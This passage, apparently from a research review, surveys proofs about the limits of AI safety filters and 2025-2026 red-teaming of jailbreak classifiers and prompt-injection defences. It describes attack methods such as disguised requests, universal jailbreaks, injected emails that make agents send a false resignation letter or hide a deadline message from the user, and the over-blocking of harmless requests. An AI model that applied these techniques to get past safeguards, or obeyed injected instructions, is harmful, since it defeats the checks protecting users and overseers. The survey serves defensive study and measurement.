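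The third step is the weak point, because ordinary models don't search every prompt for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues had to design one that does. They admit that its behaviour is contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as when a thief stole more than $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in 2016. That is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't show that any existing model has this weakness. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says that systems with such filters "can never be completely safe", but the theorem proves only that there are some models that filters can't protect.

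The disguise also gets a request past the filter without making the model more likely to comply. The modified model responds to the hidden request as the original would to the same request made openly, so if the original was trained to refuse it, the modified model refuses too.

Ball and colleagues also prove theorems about stronger filters. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or publishes a key for attackers to use, even a filter as capable as the model fails. But such a model is helping the attacker. Another theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer and may do more computing than the model. In this case, whether the answer is harmful depends on solving a puzzle, so nobody can recognise the harm in time. Something similar could happen with a complicated business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter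 is easy to build if the harm is easy to see. A jailbreak that produces forbidden instructions in plain language is usually closer to this case.

These theorems don't cover detectors that read the model's internal states. The modified model has to decode the hidden request before responding, so a detector with access to every step could read the decoded request. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from within the model, and that an AI system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment".

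### Later proofs

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved that a filter that rewrites dangerous prompts can't make every prompt safe if it also leaves safe prompts unchanged and always rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. A series of safe prompts, each slightly more dangerous than the last, can approach the point where prompts stop counting as safe. The filter leaves all of them unchanged. Since it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave the prompt exactly at that point unchanged, and so fails to make it safe.

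A computer has checked the proof, but the theorem has little bearing on most filters in use. It shows only that a borderline prompt must get through, and proving the same for clearly dangerous prompts takes further assumptions. The theorem doesn't apply to filters that block some prompts outright, because they can treat two similar prompts completely differently. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude output filters, training and human review.

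For agents, *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) traces the difficulty to their tools. A language model does a limited amount of computing for each piece of text, but an agent with external memory can in principle run any program, so it is subject to the limits that apply to programs in general. By contrast, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that a defence can work without recognising attacks. Before the agent first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses any tool that an injection could misuse. The proof covers only agents that follow a plan fixed in advance, and it depends on some assumptions about the attacks.

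### Worst cases and tolerable losses

Where their assumptions hold, these proofs rule out eliminating attacks by filtering alone. They don't rule out containing attacks, because they count a filter that misses one attack in a million as imperfect, just like one that misses half. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security in AI agents, overlooks this difference when it argues that nobody can decide in general what an agent will do, and that this "renders risk pre-quantification impossible". Insurers can't predict which houses will burn down, but they can estimate how many will. Testing laboratories measure how much malware antivirus products miss, despite Cohen's proof.

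Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a month against a service and 0.1% succeed. If each success costs £50, the monthly loss is £500, which many businesses could accept, but if each costs £1 million, the loss is £10 million. The proofs don't include these numbers, which have to come from tests, such as those of recent classifiers, and records of real use.

The number of attempts an attacker needs also matters. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose that keeping the probability of failure to at most ε takes an attacker at least log2(1/ε) / I queries, where I is the number of bits of useful information in each reply. This can't be right in every case, because a one-bit reply can settle a yes-or-no question, but the formula would require seven such replies for a 1% chance of failure. Their experiments on seven models are more useful. Adaptive attackers who saw only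 the model's answers needed about 1,000 queries. Those who also saw the probabilities the model gave to possible words needed about 100, and those who saw its full reasoning needed a few dozen. A service that hides the probabilities and reasoning and closes an account after 50 suspicious messages could therefore stop many attacks, unless the attacker can easily open more accounts.

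## Classifiers against jailbreaks, 2025 to 2026

People can estimate how much work it takes to get past a good filter by trying to break it, though proofs can't settle the question. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid for thousands of hours of this red-teaming on the classifiers that stop their models from helping with weapons and cyberattacks. By 2026, the best of these classifiers cost little to run and took experts hours to defeat. Government testers still got past nearly every system they tried, and some rival models remained very easy to jailbreak.

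The companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse from one request to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, argues that somebody making a biological weapon would need help with one problem after another, and that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. Without a universal jailbreak, an attacker who needs a new trick for each exchange will be slow and easy to notice.

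### Written rules and invented examples

A classifier learns from examples, and real conversations about building weapons are fortunately rare. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company made its own:

1. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.
2. Claude wrote many requests and answers of each kind.
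3. Anthropic added variety by translating these examples into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. It trained one classifier to check what the user sends and another to check what the model writes. The training also included harmless requests written by a contractor, to reduce false positives.

If somebody discovers a new kind of attack, Anthropic can change the rules and generate thousands of examples of it.

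### Three thousand hours and a public contest

Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by Anthropic's estimate, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

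Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. These succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which could be due to chance. They also increased the computing required by 23.7%.

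The 4.4% figure is weaker evidence than the 3,000 hours of attacks, because the prompts behind it were fixed in advance, although some of them were aimed at classifiers of this kind. But those hours were spent attacking the prototype, so Anthropic had not yet shown that a single system could be both robust and practical.

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone try, for a week, to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants who got an answer to at least one question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

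The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though normally it could investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers on what it found. But a real attacker may already know some of the answers and need a jailbreak for only the rest.

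### Reading both sides of a conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further tests exposed. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material so that the input classifier didn't detect it. They could also get the model to answer in disguised language, which the output classifier couldn't always interpret because it didn't receive the request. Glukhov and colleagues' proof about hidden codes describes the extreme form of this second problem.

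Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of these attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult multiple-choice science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

The researchers therefore replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the user's message and then checks the answer in the context of that message as the model writes it. It was harder to beat but cost 50% more to run than the separate checks, because a larger model now read every answer.

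To reduce compute, they put a lighter classifier in front of the main one. The lighter classifier uses about a third as much compute, reads every exchange, and passes roughly 10% of them to the main classifier, which makes the decision. It can raise many false alarms because flagging an exchange leads to a second check, not a refusal. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the pair uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used.

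### Probes of internal states

The last version replaces the cheap classifier with something cheaper still. As a model processes each token, it calculates thousands of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + ... + b

Here a1, a2 and so on are the activations, w1, w2 and so on are the weights, and b is a constant. A high score suggests that the exchange is harmful. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

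A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so in training the researchers averaged the scores of 16 tokens in a row. If 15 tokens score −3 and one scores 20, the average is about −1.6, and the probe does not flag the text. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which needs less memory.

The researchers also had to train the probe on conversations that start innocently and then turn harmful. For example, two conversations might open with the same chemistry homework, but only one goes on to ask about weapons. Each conversation has a single label, "harmless" or "harmful", that covers all of it. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful, because it appears once under each label. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. The probe could then rate the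 homework as harmless and raise its score only when the conversation turned to weapons.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, argues that internal states are harder for an attacker to manipulate than text. This is plausible, because a model has to interpret a disguised request before it can answer. But an attacker might find a wording that the model can interpret and the probe doesn't detect.

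The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of them, which are then scored by a weighted average of the probe (55%) and the classifier (45%). On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the combination let through fewer harmful answers than either part did alone. However, the attacks were static, and the researchers chose the blend that did best on those same recordings.

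### How often the red-teamers succeeded

Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack all four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk weakness if it got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The cost column shows how much computing each system adds, relative to the oldest one.

| System | High-risk weaknesses | Attack queries | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
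|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest result is that classifiers now add much less to the cost of running a model. The first generation added 23.7%, while Anthropic says the newest system adds about 1%, which leaves a company little reason to keep it switched off.

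The gain in robustness is less certain because the red-teamers found so few weaknesses. If the probe had made no difference, they would have had about an even chance of finding at most one weakness in 198,000 queries. The three newer systems together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate, which is harder to attribute to chance. The test conditions also differed, since the oldest system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4 and the newest guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two systems, the researchers also raised the top prize to $35,000 and replaced half of the questions.

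Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak, in the sense of one that answers all eight questions, for either two-stage system. However, Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The rates in the table therefore describe people seeking a prize, and the best attackers can do better.

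Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as a drop of 87%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic, so the like-for-like drop, from 0.073% to 0.05%, was closer to a third. Both rates are low. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million exchanges. Even if only 20 of those came from people seeking weapons and the other 480 were mistakes, each mistake would deny an honest user one answer.

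### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has its own experts attack companies' systems before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

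This was one team's experience with two systems, which may have come from different companies, so it doesn't show that models in general became 40 times harder to jailbreak. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and progress was uneven. Biology was much better defended than other subjects, and basic, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. More capable models were hardly more resistant, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. According to UK AISI, the most important factor was how much work the company had put into its defences.

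That work achieves little for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can switch off any classifier and cheaply train the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't patch their copies.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack beat classifiers from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but triggered so many flags that the companies would probably have banned an ordinary account.

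The institute's later tests of OpenAI's models concerned cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI gave them, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its defences, but the institute couldn't check whether the final defences worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration error.

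For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations. If the activations look dangerous, the system pauses the answer while a second model determines whether to block it. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking test, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the defences on, it solved 10.0%, and none after OpenAI strengthened them.

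That last result covers only the attack OpenAI was trying to stop. Over several rounds of attacks and fixes with OpenAI, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and it expected to find similar ones if it continued. Unlike criminals, the testers could read the exact rules, the guard model's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts. Even so, the fixes seem to have resembled virus signatures, in that each stopped a known attack but not the next one.

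Cyberattacks are also a harder subject to police than biological weapons, because defenders and criminals ask many of the same questions. In deliberately difficult tests, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of biological cases and 80.6% of cyber cases. This fits Schulhoff's view that a model can refuse a whole topic more easily than it can judge which requests within it are acceptable.

### The price of a jailbreak

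An attacker refused by one model can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research organisation FAR.AI compared four models under the same conditions in July 2026. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic parts, then wrote software that combined these in new ways and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and calculated how much an attacker using the software would have to spend to find one.

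| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, estimated above $14,000 |

The upper figure is a minimum and applies only to this search method. FAR.AI notes that it withheld some attacks, that nobody is selling jailbreaks at these prices, and that a model that passed may not be secure. Skilled attackers can also do much better than the software. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

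UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6 shows how large the difference can be. At a hypothetical wage of $200 an hour, ten hours of an expert's time would cost $2,000, far below $14,000. The institute's privileged access probably explains part of this gap, but not every attacker would need to spend $14,000 to break GPT-5.6.

The comparison between models is more reliable, because all four were tested with the same software. The best two cost at least 240 times as much to break as Grok 4.5. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other companies already use defences against each one. So the cheap jailbreaks reflect what some developers chose to spend on defence, and are poor evidence that jailbreaks can't be contained. But they limit what careful developers can achieve alone, since a weapon-maker needs only one capable enough model that is badly guarded.

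### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A second version, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that day, said the government's letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that essentially asked the model to read a particular program and fix its faults. The news report *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* notes that earlier export controls had mostly covered chips and computing equipment. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an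 escalation in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

A fuller account came on 30 June, when the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. The public account of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak. But comparing the jailbroken model with what was already available is the right way to judge how much the jailbreak helped an attacker.

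Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. The company said researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Before the release, the US government, UK AISI and private companies had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. On 30 June Anthropic still knew of none, but it expected somebody to find one eventually.

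All users lost access to the product for nearly three weeks because of a narrow jailbreak, although nobody had reported any harm from it. Anthropic objected that the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models. That is probably true, because the standard effectively requires companies to eliminate jailbreaks, and UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which are much more serious than narrow ones, in every system covered by its trends report.

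Fable 5's defences also inconvenienced honest users. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them might still reach only harmless material. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and it was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The new classifier flagged even more ordinary programming work. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user usually still gets an answer. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, which customers disliked.

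The margin was wider than it needed to be, at least for biology. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that cut by about 85% the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model. Many of these were everyday questions about symptoms or test results. Cunningham and colleagues measured their system's very low refusal rate on an earlier model, so that rate doesn't describe what Fable 5's users experienced that summer.

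### Rating a jailbreak's severity

The dispute over Fable 5 arose partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft that Anthropic published after the model's return rates cyber jailbreaks from CJS-0, which is merely informative, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating adds up scores for four things:

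- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would be. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating, and assessors can go above it, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem.

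Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated high. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw today rates CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would also score at or near zero for capability gain, based on Anthropic's account of the report.

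The scale suits a policy of containment because it measures added harm rather than whether a jailbreak exists. But its baseline includes other companies' models, so weak safeguards at one company can lower the rating of a jailbreak at another. If a poorly guarded model will help with a cyberattack for $24, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a well-guarded model adds little harm and scores low. The low score is accurate, but it gives nobody a reason to fix the poorly guarded model.

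## Models trained against automated attackers, December 2025 to November 2026

Since the test of 12 defences in October 2025, AI companies have trained their models against other models that continually generate new attacks. By September 2026, a new OpenAI model resisted more than 99% of the injections from the company's own attacker. But Google DeepMind's most robust Gemini model still failed to resist attacks in about a third of test scenarios when an equally capable attacker had a few hundred tries at each.

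### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. Its agent can click, type and send email from the user's accounts, so a prompt injection on any page or in any message could do real damage. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for injections that work on this agent:

1. An attacker, which is itself a language model, drafts an injection.
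2. A simulator runs the agent on the draft and returns everything the agent did, including its private reasoning.
3. The attacker revises the draft and tests it again, several times, before submitting a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker on its successes and failures.
5. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks it currently fails to resist, then sends the new version to users.

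In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. In December 2025, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a version of the agent trained against the new attacks.

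OpenAI's loop lets the defender test privately, as crypting services let malware sellers do, and outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning. But OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the update helped. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive.

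### The Gray Swan competition

Better figures came from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan in late 2025. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on agents built on 13 models. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and let the contestant write part of one email, file or web page that the agent would read. The contestant had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, hide it from the user. For example, an agent checking for urgent emails might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

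Contestants broke every model, but some much more often than others. Attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. Contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and Opus 4.5 in 13. Google had said that training on attacks significantly improved the Gemini 2.5 models, and Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called them "our most secure model family to date", which may have been true compared with earlier Gemini models.

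The contest was easier than a real attack in one respect, because contestants could read the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which action to trigger. But they were far from running out of ideas, since successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, even for the most robust models.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this one-way pattern. Attackers who beat the best-defended model can therefore attack most others too, but practising on a weak free model teaches them little about how to beat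 the best one.

### GPT-Red and self-play

In July 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a stronger attacker that also targets agents which write code, read email or use other software. OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5, according to a research paper also titled *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). Training it took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent main models. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red.

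The method is called self-play, because the attacker and a group of defending models train at the same time. Each round of attacks on an agent goes roughly as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender and a place where a stranger could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red receives a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outside address. It tests drafts on the defender and submits one.
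3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a stranger couldn't reach.
4. The defender carries on with its task and reads the attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task.
5. Training adjusts both models, and the next round begins.

If a defender did not have to finish the task, it could earn its reward by stopping whenever it read anything suspicious. Once a defender learns to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another to earn a reward.

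Lowd and Meek's work on spam filters left open whether a defender can learn as fast as an attacker that keeps searching. Self-play addresses that question. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that the defender's resistance to attacks outside its training rose almost continuously and ended higher than when it trained against an attacker that didn't learn.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in unfamiliar scenarios, using its own copy of the Gray Swan set with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Part of this lead came from GPT-Red's ability to test drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single untested attack, and much better when it could test drafts first. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of kinds of attack that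 GPT-Red would miss.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked Vendy, a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation of it. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents as well, and cancel another customer's order. Practice on a good simulation can therefore carry over to a live agent.

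### The retrained models' scores

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reported that the Sol version then failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In a direct injection, the user writes the attack, for example to make a chatbot reveal a code that its developer told it to keep secret, so it is closer to a jailbreak than to an indirect injection. Sol's average failure rate on indirect injections was 3.77%, about 75 times as high, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

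OpenAI ran both the attacker and the defender in these tests, so GPT-5.6 might have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks without becoming much safer against anyone else's. To check, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole groups of tasks out of training, including all those for coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests, although grading errors may have lowered the scores. The training clearly carried over to new situations, but much less completely than the 0.05% figure might suggest.

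GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack in a set from the Gray Swan competition, but those attacks were static and written for older models. Repeated attempts still beat GPT-5.6 Sol fairly often in the results Schneier discussed in July.

A test with a single attacker can also miss weaknesses that another attacker would find. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had three leading models attack one another in 21 scenarios. First attempts succeeded at most 1% of the time, but attackers given 15 rounds to adapt succeeded 8.3% to 19.0% of the time, depending on the defender. Together, the three attackers found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best of them did alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall results but different weaknesses. In one scenario, attacks succeeded against Opus 60% of the time and against GPT-5.4 only 7% of the time.

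OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports another large improvement from the same kind of training. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones. The failure rate for indirect injections fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI also retired two older injection tests because recent models passed them too easily.

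These rates are averages over single attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once at the older failure rate and 19% at Astra's. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true chances are probably lower, but repetition still helps attackers a lot. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time in one setting. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Anthropic has improved since then, and said in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

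### More attacks or more kinds of attack

A company can collect thousands of successful attacks that all use the same trick. In OpenAI's early trials, an attacker that faced only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses made it vary its approach.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, studied how such repetition affects the defender. They compared two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 practice tasks, then trained small agents on the attacks that had succeeded. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), who built PISmith and described it in *PISmith*, found that leading defences could not both resist it and stay fully useful.

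PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks against the small model Qwen3-4B and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. Yet the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack after reinforcement learning. When He and colleagues tried three unfamiliar attacks on each agent, the most successful attack on each worked on 47.5% of tasks for the agent trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

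The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of four such comparisons, but the evidence is limited. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the test had only 40 tasks, so the largest gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other three gaps were only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. Zorz also notes that He and colleagues had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-4B. Both collections therefore made that model harder to hijack. The study suggests that a larger collection can teach an agent less than a smaller one, but not that extra attacks leave it worse off than no training.

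Repetition is a plausible explanation. He and colleagues sorted the attacks by how they redirected the agent, ignoring the wording, and found that both attackers soon stopped producing new methods. Both had incentives to vary their attacks, but these were based on differences in text, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its incentive by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. Virus writers similarly change a file's bytes without changing its behaviour, but here the defender pays to generate the variants.

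PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own system, gives the attacker an extra reward for succeeding with a method it hasn't found before. After training with PIPETTE, three small models failed on between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks, even when the attacker had about 250 tries at each.

Such training can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of them before training on the two older collections and between 15% and 30% afterwards, depending on the collection and the training method. In such cases, low attack rates may partly reflect an agent that gives up easily. PIPETTE avoided this with Qwen3-4B, which completed 62% of ordinary tasks before training and 65% afterwards. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-5.6 became more robust without losing ordinary abilities.

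### Google DeepMind's agent swarm

By autumn 2026, attacks left over from the Gray Swan competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) tested whether the models had become immune or the attacks were too weak.

They wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal was harmless but unrelated to the user's task. In one, the user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the injection is meant to make it record a blood pressure reading in a health app. As Ye and colleagues argued, a model may resist an injection only because the request looks harmful. A harmless goal removes that reason, so the test measures whether the agent follows instructions in text that it should treat as data. Kurakin and colleagues add that an attacker could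 combine several harmless-looking steps into a harmful result. But most criminals want money or data, so models may resist real attacks better than these test attacks.

The attacker was 16 copies of one model, working in eight teams of two. Each copy could test 20 injections, for up to 320 per scenario. The teams started with different strategies, shared notes and could look up the best attempts so far. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the detectors and other safeguards that normally surround Gemini, so the results apply only to the models themselves.

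The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the defender resisted every attempt.

| Defender | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
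| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by weaker Gemini models within 150 queries. When the attacker was another copy of Argon, it resisted attack in 87% of scenarios, and in 66% at the full budget. When the attacker was Gemini 3.8 Flash, letting it read Argon's reasoning lowered Argon's resistance from 100% to 92%.

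The 87% may be too optimistic, because the attackers worked from a fixed list of strategies. In a separate experiment, Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash starting from an empty list. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios when Argon couldn't add to the list, but in only 5% when Argon could record each new method that worked and reuse it in later scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues report no such test with Argon as the defender, but a real attacker would reuse what works.

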